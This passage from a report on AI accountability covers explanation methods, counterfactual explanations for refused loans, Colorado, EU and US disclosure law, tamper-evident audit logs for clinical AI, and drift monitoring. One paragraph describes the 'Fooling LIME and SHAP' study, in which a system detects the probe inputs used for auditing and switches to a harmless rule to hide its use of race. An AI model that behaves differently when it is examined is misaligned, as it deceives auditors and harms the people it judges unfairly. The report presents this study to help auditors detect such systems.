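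Even developers can't fully rely on these methods. Nicolson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations failed to reveal false patterns, and others in which heat maps didn't depend on the model they were supposed to explain. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists instability and a poor match to the model's logic among the common failures.

A dishonest developer can also deliberately make attribution methods give misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with the two best-known methods. Both feed a model many altered copies of a case and record how the output changes. The altered copies often look unlike real people, so a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a system that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an altered copy. The attributions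 then pointed to the harmless inputs and hid the role of race. An auditor should therefore not accept a vendor's attribution chart as proof that a system is fair, and should compare the system's outputs across groups of real applicants or patients.

The decisive test of Rudin's position is to compare the best readable model with the best black box on the same patients. Suppose that, with the same number of alerts, the black box catches 170 of 200 sepsis cases and the readable model catches 160. The readable model is then worth choosing only if understanding it helps staff find more than ten cases they would miss with the black box. Ghassemi and colleagues' position would be stronger if trials showed that well-validated systems help patients as much without explanations as with them. Trials so far tend to support their position on catching errors, but almost all measure answers to written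 or image-based cases, not patients' health.

To test whether explanations help auditors find flaws, researchers would need to have auditors inspect a set of models, some with a hidden flaw, and show explanations to only half of the auditors. They would have to count false alarms as well as flaws found. A hospital can run a similar test on its own reviewers by planting errors and showing explanations for a random half of them. To reliably detect an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, it would need nearly 400 planted errors with explanations and as many without, so most hospitals would have to pool their results.

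## Explaining a decision to the person affected

The person affected by a decision usually gets an explanation after it has been made, and wants different things from it than a doctor who uses one while still deciding. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell distinguish three purposes of an explanation: to help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. An explanation needs different content for each purpose.

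| Purpose | What the person needs | Example for a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| To understand | The decision, the system's part in it and the facts that mattered most | "Your score was below our cut-off, mainly because of your credit use" |
| To contest | The data, their source, the rule, and where and by when to object | "A credit bureau reported three years without default; you can dispute this until 1 March" |
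| To do better | A change that would be enough, and how long the offer stands | "If you use a third of your credit limit, we will approve this loan within six months" |

### A worked counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands + 40 × years without default − 3 × percentage of credit used,

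and refuses anyone below 400. An applicant earns €40,000, has gone three years without a default and uses 50% of their credit limit. The score is 300 + 80 + 120 − 150 = 350, which is 50 points short. Any one of three changes would close the gap.

| Change | Points gained | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to €65,000 | 25 × 2 = 50 | Probably a different job |
| Years without default rise to 4.25 | 1.25 × 40 = 50 | Waiting 15 months |
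| Credit use falls to about 33% | 16.7 × 3 = 50 | Repaying €1,000, if the limit is €6,000 |

All three statements are true, so whoever writes the letter influences what the applicant tries next. A lender that mentions only income will discourage someone who could have qualified by repaying €1,000. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) makes a similar point. A lender can't tell which change is easiest for an applicant without knowing much more about their life.

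Leaving the choice to software doesn't remove this power. Many programs look for the smallest change, but somebody has to decide how to compare euros with years. One method divides each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If the typical variation is €20,000, five years and 25 percentage points, the three changes come to 1.25, 0.25 and 0.67. The program would recommend 15 more months without a default, the one change the applicant can't speed up. Showing all three changes, or letting applicants try combinations, would be better. For example, a €5,000 raise and credit use of 36% would also be enough.

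A counterfactual doesn't guarantee that a later application will succeed. If the lender raises its cut-off to 420 while the applicant is paying off debt, it will refuse them again even though they followed its advice. The lender should therefore say how long its advice will remain valid.

A counterfactual can also be true and hide the real problem. Suppose another lender's formula deducts 60 points from foreign nationals, and a foreign applicant is refused with a score of 350. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that €25,000 more income would have been enough. But without the deduction, they would have scored 410 and received the loan. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know all the inputs, including those they can't change.

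### From notice to appeal in Colorado

Colorado's new act, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers the whole sequence from first notice to appeal. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, a deployer whose system materially influences a decision must provide:

1. *Notice before use.* People must learn that the deployer uses such technology in decisions about them, and how to find out more. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link beside the application form.
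2. *An explanation after an adverse decision.* Within 30 days, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also offer a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
3. *Access and correction.* On request, the deployer must explain how to obtain the data and correct factual errors. It does not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores.
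4. *Appeal.* The person can ask for human review, within the limits described earlier.

The third step can decide a case. If the applicant in the example had really gone five years without a default, the correct score would be 430. The lender could ignore a complaint that a score of 350 was unfair, but it would have to correct the number of years. The applicant could then ask for reconsideration.

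In the second step, the act doesn't expressly require the deployer to give its reasons, so the deployer might comply by writing only "We refused your application, and an automated score strongly influenced our decision." The attorney general can specify the content of these letters in the rules due by 1 January. A deployer that wants fewer pointless appeals should include its main reasons anyway.

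### Reason codes in American credit

Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually choose from standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "balances too high compared with credit limits".

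A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants contest the data. If a lender relied on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant about their right to get a free copy and dispute errors. It must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it.

Reason codes depend on a comparison the applicant never sees. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant with either those who only just passed or all applicants. Here are both methods for the applicant in the example, using invented averages.

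| Input | Average of those who just passed | Points behind them | Average of all applicants | Points behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €55,000 | 30 | €60,000 | 40 |
| Years without default | 4 | 40 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Credit use | 55% | None (15 ahead) | 30% | 60 |

With the first method, the lender would cite the short time since the last default, then income. With the second, the lender would cite credit use first. An applicant who received the first letter might never think of repaying €1,000. The lender would not have to state in either letter how much improvement is enough, so reason codes help applicants understand a refusal more than they help them reverse it.

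These duties still applied in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, stated in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex model. The bureau has withdrawn dozens of guidance documents since May 2025, but the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerns discrimination and special lending programmes, not these notices. In Colorado, a federal notice also counts as the state notice if it contains everything the state requires. The lender can add a short statement that automated technology influenced the decision and explain how applicants can exercise their state rights.

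### Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply if they use health data. Under Article 15, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

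In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU decided who has these duties when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions. According to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee had made the final decision.

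The judges held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. On a narrower reading, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bureau would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank would not have had the information. The judges didn't specify how strongly the lender must rely on the score. How often its staff override the score would be good evidence. A bank that refuses 98% of low scorers is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60% could argue that its staff make the decisions.

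The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the content of the explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, although the operator had refused her on the grounds that she wasn't.

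An expert in the Austrian proceedings would have required the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding 12 months. The Court of Justice of the EU took a different approach:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
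- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The last point allows a counterfactual as an explanation in some cases but does not require one. The words "actually applied" matter just as much, because a language model could easily write a plausible letter about a refusal that another program had made. The letter would probably fall short unless its reasons matched the ones that produced the refusal.

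### A pending amendment and Article 86

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in COM(2025) 837 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would let a company use Article 22's contract exception for automated decisions even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies could also charge for excessive access requests or refuse them, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. This could affect refused applicants, who get an explanation through an access request.

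The Council seemed unconvinced by the proposed change to Article 22 in March, when a draft compromise apparently dropped it (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the Council and Parliament adopt a final text, the current Article 22 and both rulings apply.

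Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. If a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so fully automated decisions will mostly remain under the GDPR. A job applicant would rely on Article 86 if the recruiter read their file and also looked at a score from the system.

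In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so it doesn't owe anyone an explanation. That is probably the better reading, although a refused applicant loses nothing by asking now.

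### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Companies object that explanations reveal trade secrets, and this concern is reasonable for simple models. The three changes in the worked example are each worth exactly 50 points, so anyone who sees them can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2:40:3. One explanation of a complex model reveals much less, because the effect of each input varies from case to case.

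The EU and Colorado have different rules on withholding trade secrets when explaining a decision. In the EU, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is slower than Colorado's approach, but it prevents the company from judging its own claim. The Court of Justice of the EU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In Colorado, the deployer may withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it has withheld something.

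Gaming is a better reason for caution. The applicant could open another card with a €3,000 limit and leave it unused, which would cut credit use from 50% to 33% and raise the score to 400 without reducing the debt. But someone who repays €1,000 after reading the same explanation becomes a safer borrower, which is what the lender should want. The lender could prevent the trick by ignoring recently opened accounts. Withholding the explanation would mainly hide the trick from applicants who don't have a broker to tell them about it. Secrecy is more justified for fraud checks, because a thief who learns which transaction triggers an alarm will avoid it. Colorado therefore exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes.

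Most of the work is in answering people's questions, since software can fill in the letters. If a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year, 5% of those applicants ask questions, and each answer takes half an hour, answering them takes 250 hours a year, which a bank can manage. Explaining a decision is harder for a small landlord who bought a screening tool, because the developer may be the only one who knows what information the tool uses. Colorado therefore requires developers to give deployers, such as the landlord, the information they need for their notices, and limits some of the deployers' duties to the information they have received.

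### Whether explanations help people

People can prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit. Counterfactual explanations improved their predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than ordinary causal explanations did. The volunteers still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A deployer that tests its explanation letters should therefore ask recipients what they would do next, not just whether the letter was clear.

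*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) compared several styles of explanation for decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. No style was clearly best, and style affected people's judgments of fairness mainly when they saw more than one, whereas real applicants see only one letter. The participants in either study had not been refused anything themselves, so the results are limited evidence of how people who are angry, worried or short of time would respond.

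Credit reports provide better evidence on contesting. In a 2012 study for the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 Americans reviewed their reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found and disputed an error that could have mattered, and roughly four in five of those people got a correction. As a result, 13% of all participants had a credit score change. Refused applicants usually don't have this expert help, so the result supports access combined with help more than access alone.

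Appeals often succeed, but few people make them. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied, and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals, according to the health policy organisation KFF. For every 1,000 denials, they appealed about 117, won 96 and left 883 unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate among the 883 would have been lower. But if only a quarter of those denials had been successfully appealed, that would have added another 221 wins.

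These figures cover human and automated decisions together and don't show how much the letters mattered. To find out, an insurer could randomly send half of its refused patients a letter that names the unmet criterion and the missing document, send the rest its usual letter, and compare how many appeal and how many win.

### What patients are told

Patients generally learn less about AI in their care than loan applicants learn about the scores lenders use. Colorado hospitals may include their general notice about advanced technologies with other notices about patients' rights. A patient who reads it on admission won't learn whether a nurse later came to the bedside because of a sepsis score.

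For decisions on financial assistance, the Colorado General Assembly requires hospitals to describe the decision, the AI's role and the types of information it relied on, and to explain how to request a correction or human review. But hospitals may do this through a general disclosure in advance, which can't include the reason a hospital refused a particular patient assistance.

California and Texas require some disclosure to patients when AI is used in their care. Since January 2025, California has required messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI wrote to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes sense only if the review is careful. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment,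 normally by the day they provide it.

In the EU, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act will cover AI used in emergency triage and in decisions about access to public health care. It won't cover software that reads scans or predicts sepsis if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The GDPR may not help either if a doctor makes the decision, although the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could extend to a score that staff almost always follow.

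It helps patients to know what the system recommended, whether a clinician agreed after looking at the evidence, and how to get a second opinion. This is more useful than a counterfactual, which they rarely need because they can't change factors such as their age or a past heart attack. A general notice is enough for software that sharpens scans, but a patient should get an individual explanation if an output led to care being refused or delayed, or if no clinician reviewed the output.

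## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A hospital can tell a patient what a system recommended, or answer a complaint a year later, only if someone recorded it at the time. The design of an audit trail should start from the questions an investigator will ask: which version of the system ran, what input it received, what it returned, what the person using it saw and did, and who approved the set-up.

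*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system that has been late in following up abnormal test results. In many cases, a language model had drafted the visit note. To find out whether the software contributed to the delays, investigators need to know which version and prompts were active, how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged, and who approved the wider rollout. In many organisations, these details are scattered across suppliers' documents, configuration settings and emails.

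### One complete entry

The table turns the investigator's questions into log fields, filled in for one alert from the invented sepsis score on the model card.

| Question | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which case? | Decision number, patient reference, time | 48213; patient 7730; 14 October 2026, 14:15 |
| Which version? | Model version, local settings | Version 3.2; alert threshold 30% |
| What input? | Each value used and when staff measured it | Age 71; heart rate 112 (14:10); lactate 3.1 (13:40); white cells 15.2 (13:40) |
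| What was missing? | Blank or outdated inputs | No temperature since 08:00 |
| What did it return? | Raw output and resulting action | Risk 34%; alert sent to ward nurse |
| What did the person see? | Text shown, time opened | "High sepsis risk: examine patient"; opened 14:58 |
| What did the person do? | Action, time, reason | Examined patient 15:07; called doctor because of fast breathing |
| Who approved the set-up? | Approver, date, permitted use | Sepsis committee, 12 May 2026; adults on general wards |
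| Has anyone altered the entry? | Hash of this entry and of the one before | Two codes, explained below |

An investigator needs the local settings as well as the version number, because hospitals may set different alert thresholds for the same version. The record also needs separate fields for the output and the text on the screen. This nurse saw the words "high sepsis risk" and never learned that the output was 34%.

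The log should contain the input values themselves, because the patient's record may change later. If the laboratory corrects a lactate result from 3.1 to 1.3 the next day, an investigator who follows a link to the record will see a normal value and wonder why the system raised an alert.

The software should write the alert to the log immediately and add the nurse's response as a second entry with the same decision number. If nobody responds within an hour, it should log that too. It also needs to log scores below the alert threshold, because an investigator looking into a missed case of sepsis has no alert to start from.

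### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry affects all the hashes after it.

A toy hash chain is easy to check by hand. Each entry's hash comes from multiplying the number in the entry by 17, adding three times the previous hash, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the chain starts from an agreed value, here 100.

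| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert at 34% risk | 34 × 17 + 3 × 100 = 878 | 878 |
| 2 | Nurse examined patient after 52 minutes | 52 × 17 + 3 × 878 = 3,518 | 518 |
| 3 | Doctor ordered antibiotics after 95 minutes | 95 × 17 + 3 × 518 = 3,169 | 169 |

If someone later changes the nurse's response time from 52 minutes to 12, anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 838, which doesn't match the stored 518. If the forger replaces the stored hash with 838, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash should now be 129 instead of 169. The forger has to recalculate the hash of every later entry to hide one change.

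A three-digit hash is too short for real use because a forger could find a false entry with the same hash. In the example, 1,052 minutes gives the same hash as 52. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard method with about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and changing a single character of the entry produces a completely different hash.

### What the chain can't prove

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, true or false. If a nurse labels a blood sample with the wrong patient's name, or clicks "examined" without examining the patient, the false entry passes every check. An event the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain, but comparing the log with an independent count can reveal missing entries. If a hospital has 300 patients on its wards and the system updates each score every 15 minutes, the log should contain 28,800 results a day, including entries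 that record why there was no score.

The chain also gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. That person can change entry 2, recalculate everything after it, and present a chain with no errors. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still match.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for supervising AI in hospitals, therefore has the hospital send the latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals, store the log on media that cannot be overwritten, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. In the toy example, a witness who holds the hash 169 can see that a chain ending in 129 is not the original. If the hospital sends a hash only at midnight, a forger has until then to rewrite the afternoon's alerts. Sending one every hour would shorten that window with little extra effort.

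Wu and colleagues also have the software sign each entry digitally, which helps only if the forger doesn't have the signing key. Within a single hospital, they see no need for a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations maintain jointly. It could be useful between a hospital and an insurer, since neither would want the other to control the only log.

Ojewale and colleagues point out that even an unaltered log records the order of events but not their causes. The log in the example shows that the doctor ordered antibiotics 43 minutes after the nurse examined the patient, but not whether the nurse went because of the alert or because the patient's daughter had asked for help.

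### What generative systems add

A sepsis score uses a fixed set of inputs, but a language model's answer can depend on everything in its prompt, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and any documents the software retrieved. It can also depend on settings that control how much the answers vary. The log must include all of these. For retrieved documents, it must include the passage itself or a permanent copy of that edition, because the hospital may revise its guideline before anyone investigates.

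If a system uses tools, for example to search a database or draft an order, the log should include each request the model made, the result, and whether the action went through. Without the result, an investigator can't tell whether the model misread a patient's allergy list or received an empty one.

The supplier may update a model without changing its product name. The hospital should ask for a dated version identifier in every response and advance notice of changes. If the supplier provides neither, the hospital can ask the model the same test questions every day and log the answers to help narrow down when a change happened.

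Generative systems can give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators can't rely on rerunning it. Suppose a hospital's model recommends a wrong dose in one run out of 20. If an investigator repeats the prompt ten times, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the error never appears, even with the same model and settings. The hospital therefore has to save the original answer. It should also save the version the doctor signed, because comparing the two shows what the doctor changed.

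### Two proposals from 2026

In their January proposal, Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit trail into three layers. The first captures events, the second stores them in a hash chain, and the third lets an auditor check the chain and filter it, for example to list everything that happened to one model between two dates.

One useful idea is to record management decisions in the same log as technical events. The log would include three types of decision: approvals, waivers of a normal safeguard under stated conditions, and formal statements, for instance that testing is complete. Each entry would give the person responsible, the reason and the scope. A regulator or hospital could then require an approval to appear in the log before any launch, and an investigator would quickly find out if a team had launched first and obtained approval afterwards.

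They also help when the developer and the hospital each hold part of the history. A developer that won't share its internal records can publish a signed reference to an entry, with the model version and hashes of the relevant files. If a dispute arises, an auditor can use the hashes to check that the files the developer produces are the originals.

The prototype is a small, open-source library with a short sample log. Ojewale and colleagues built it to show that developers can add such logging with few changes to their code, and they did not test it in a working organisation. To protect privacy, the library records hashes of requests and responses, with at most a short preview. A hospital that adopted it could use a hash to prove that a saved answer is genuine, but could not recover the answer from the hash, so it would still have to store the full text elsewhere.

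ClinGuard, published in October, covers medical coordination tasks such as finding a nursing facility for a patient leaving hospital. A language model proposes each step, and separate software with fixed rules approves it, sends it back, blocks it or refers it to a person. Every proposal produces a decision record that lists the evidence, the rules applied and their versions, the rejected alternatives, and the people who must sign.

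In one worked example, the model proposes sending a referral without a required screening form. The record shows which rule the proposal broke and the instruction to obtain the form. It also shows that the system rejected one facility because nobody had confirmed it could provide the necessary care, and another because it was outside the patient's insurance network. Few hospital records contain this much detail about the options that staff turned down.

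In the same example, one of the links to the patient's data is a search for the latest creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. If an investigator repeats the search a week later, it may return a newer result. The hash would show that the result was different, but the investigator could not recover the old value from it, so a hospital would have to keep a full copy of the data the system used.

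Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on synthetic and past patient data, but never in live care. Adding an entry to the log took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. The language model took up nearly all of the time per transaction and the supervising software as a whole less than 1%, so concern about speed is a poor reason not to keep a log.

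The tests provide less evidence on whether the records would be useful. No transaction reached approval, partly because the test data lacked required forms, so there were no completed actions to reconstruct. The team has proposed a trial at Duke University's hospitals, with time to placement and amount of repeated work as its main outcomes. Three of the five authors are named as inventors on a pending patent application for the system.

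ClinGuard authorises no action if it can't write to the log. This is reasonable for a referral, which can wait an hour, but holding back a sepsis alert could be fatal. Sepsis software should therefore show the alert anyway, save the log entry locally and add it to the chain when the log is working again.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor the system in use. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and these include the people who verified the result. For a sepsis score or a credit model, the developer decides which events are relevant, and could leave out what the nurse or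 loan officer did.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require developers and deployers to keep the logs, but only those under their control. If a supplier runs the software on its own servers, the hospital may have no logs to keep. Authorities can request the developer's logs, but the hospital needs a contract that gives it access.

Colorado's act requires records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". It lists version identifiers and change logs as examples, and doesn't expressly require records of inputs or outputs. But under the act's definition of human review, a lender's reviewer must consider the applicant's income records, and the lender would struggle to prove that this happened without a record of the review.

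| Law | Who keeps records | What they keep | Minimum period | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Developer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Developer | Technical documentation | Ten years after launch | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
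| Colorado | Developer | Versions, change logs, update notices | Three years after creating the record | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Deployer | Records that demonstrate compliance | Three years after the decision | 1 January 2027 |

The EU requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change this. Banks keep their logs under financial services law instead. If a decision were made on 1 March 2028, a deployer that keeps only the minimum could delete the log on 1 September that year, while a Colorado lender would have to keep its records until March 2031. Under the EU minimum, an investigator who arrived seven years after launch, as in the Dutch childcare case, might find a full description of how the developer designed the system but no record of the decisions it influenced.

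Technical standards should eventually fill in the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two that support Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that connects the technical work to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

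Most American hospitals are exempt from Colorado's duty. They must follow HIPAA's Security Rule, whose technical safeguards include audit logs, according to Global Relay. Because the rule is meant to protect patients' data, an access log may show that a nurse opened a patient's record at 14:58 without showing the sepsis score or the version of the model that produced it. The US health department's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed stricter security requirements. The department has since moved the target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The existing rule therefore still applies in December 2026.

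Certification of health record software adds another check. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the criteria on tamper-resistant logs and audit reports for removal, but ONC eventually kept them as part of a group of 13 security criteria. According to Alabama HIMSS, an earlier rule would have made both compulsory for certified decision support tools from 1 January 2028. ONC has since revised the decision support criterion, so hospitals should ask their suppliers whether they still plan to meet that date.

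### How much to keep, and for how long

Sepsis scores take up little storage, so its cost is a weak reason not to log them. The hospital with 28,800 results a day would produce about 10.5 million entries a year, which at two kilobytes each would take up 21 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. If the software saved 500 kilobytes of the patient's record with every score, the total would be about five terabytes, which a hospital could still afford. Storage becomes expensive with scans and video, so it makes sense to store one protected copy of each file and put its hash in the log.

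Privacy is a stronger objection, because a detailed log is a second copy of patients' most sensitive data that a thief could take. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible, keeping fuller records under stricter access controls, and recording who views the log. These precautions are sensible, but if too much is removed, such as the lactate value, nobody can check whether the system had the right data.

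Hash chains also create a problem when the law requires a hospital to delete someone's data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the data in a separate file and put only its hash in the chain, so that the hospital can delete the file without breaking the chain. However, a short value is easy to guess from its hash. A temperature between 35.0 and 42.0 degrees, recorded to one decimal place, has only 71 possible values, so anyone could hash all 71 and find the match. The software should add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and the hospital should delete that number along with the file.

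Staff have privacy interests too. If a log shows that a nurse took 52 minutes to respond to an alert, the hospital could use it to discover that the ward was short of staff, or a manager could use it to punish the nurse. Nurses who expect punishment may open every alert immediately and examine the patient later, which would make the log less accurate. The hospital should decide in advance who may use response times and for what.

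A reasonable compromise is to keep full entries at least until the deadline for complaints and legal claims has passed, then delete the personal content. If that is too expensive, the hospital could shorten the period for routine cases but keep a random sample of them. If it kept only cases that led to an alert or a complaint, investigators would have no routine cases to compare them with.

### How logs fail in practice

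Many logs don't include the software version because the team that updates the software doesn't maintain the log. An entry may name the product but leave out a change to its threshold. The logging software should read the version and settings from the running system each time it records a decision, instead of relying on staff to update a field.

Overrides go unrecorded because people often disagree with a system without entering their disagreement in it. A doctor who distrusts an alert may ignore it, and a loan officer may call a colleague and approve the application in another program. Wu and colleagues note that when a clinician reviews a suggestion, the record usually lacks the reason for the decision. The letters about Medicare's WISeR pilot had a similar gap.

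Mismatched clocks can also mislead investigators. If the laboratory's clock runs ten minutes ahead of the ward's, the log may show a result arriving after the alert that used it. Hospitals should synchronise the clocks and log both when each measurement was taken and when the system received it.

Often nobody reads the log or notices what is missing from it until something goes wrong. Checking the hashes is easy to automate and, at the speed Wu and colleagues measured, would take about 70 seconds for a year of sepsis scores. A person has to check whether the entries make sense. Each month, someone outside the team that runs the system could pick 30 decisions at random and try to answer the investigator's questions from the log alone. If one entry in ten lacks the model version, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such entry, compared with 65% for a sample of ten. The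 reviewer should also ask the nurse or loan officer about a few recent cases, because that is the only way to find out that nobody went to the bedside of a patient recorded as "examined".

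## Monitoring, incident reports and changes after launch

Investigators can use the logs that let them reconstruct one decision to check whether a system's decisions are getting worse overall. Local validation measures performance at launch, but patients, equipment and treatments keep changing, and any of these changes can cause performance to drift.

### Where drift comes from

| What changes | Clinical example | Effect |
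|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | A hospital opens a ward for frail older people | The model scores more patients of a kind that was rare in its training data |
| How common the condition is | Sepsis falls from 10% to 5% of admissions | Fewer alerts are right |
| Link between inputs and outcome | A new virus causes fever without bacterial sepsis | Fever becomes a poor warning sign |
| Measurement | A laboratory switches to a new test kit | The same patient gets a different reading |
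| Surrounding software | A technician renames a type of scan | The model stops receiving those scans |
| Staff behaviour | Doctors order blood tests less often | The model relies on older results |

The remedy depends on the cause. If sepsis becomes less common, the model still works as well as before, and raising the alert threshold may be enough. If the link between inputs and outcome has changed, the developer probably has to retrain the model. Neither fix will work if the model has stopped receiving scans.

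Some of the clearest cases of models getting worse after launch came during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm that reminds doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. The oncologist who led the study said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy.

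Some drift has little effect on a model's predictions. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health fund, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In March 2023 it switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases, and its monitoring system detected the shift in readings by the middle of the year. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a simulation in which the shift went uncorrected. After 18 months, the predicted risk would have moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. The same shift in a more important input could have caused serious harm.

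### Why outcomes mislead

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal drift, but outcomes can arrive late. Clalit's model predicts hospital admissions over the following year, so nobody can fully check a prediction until the year is over.

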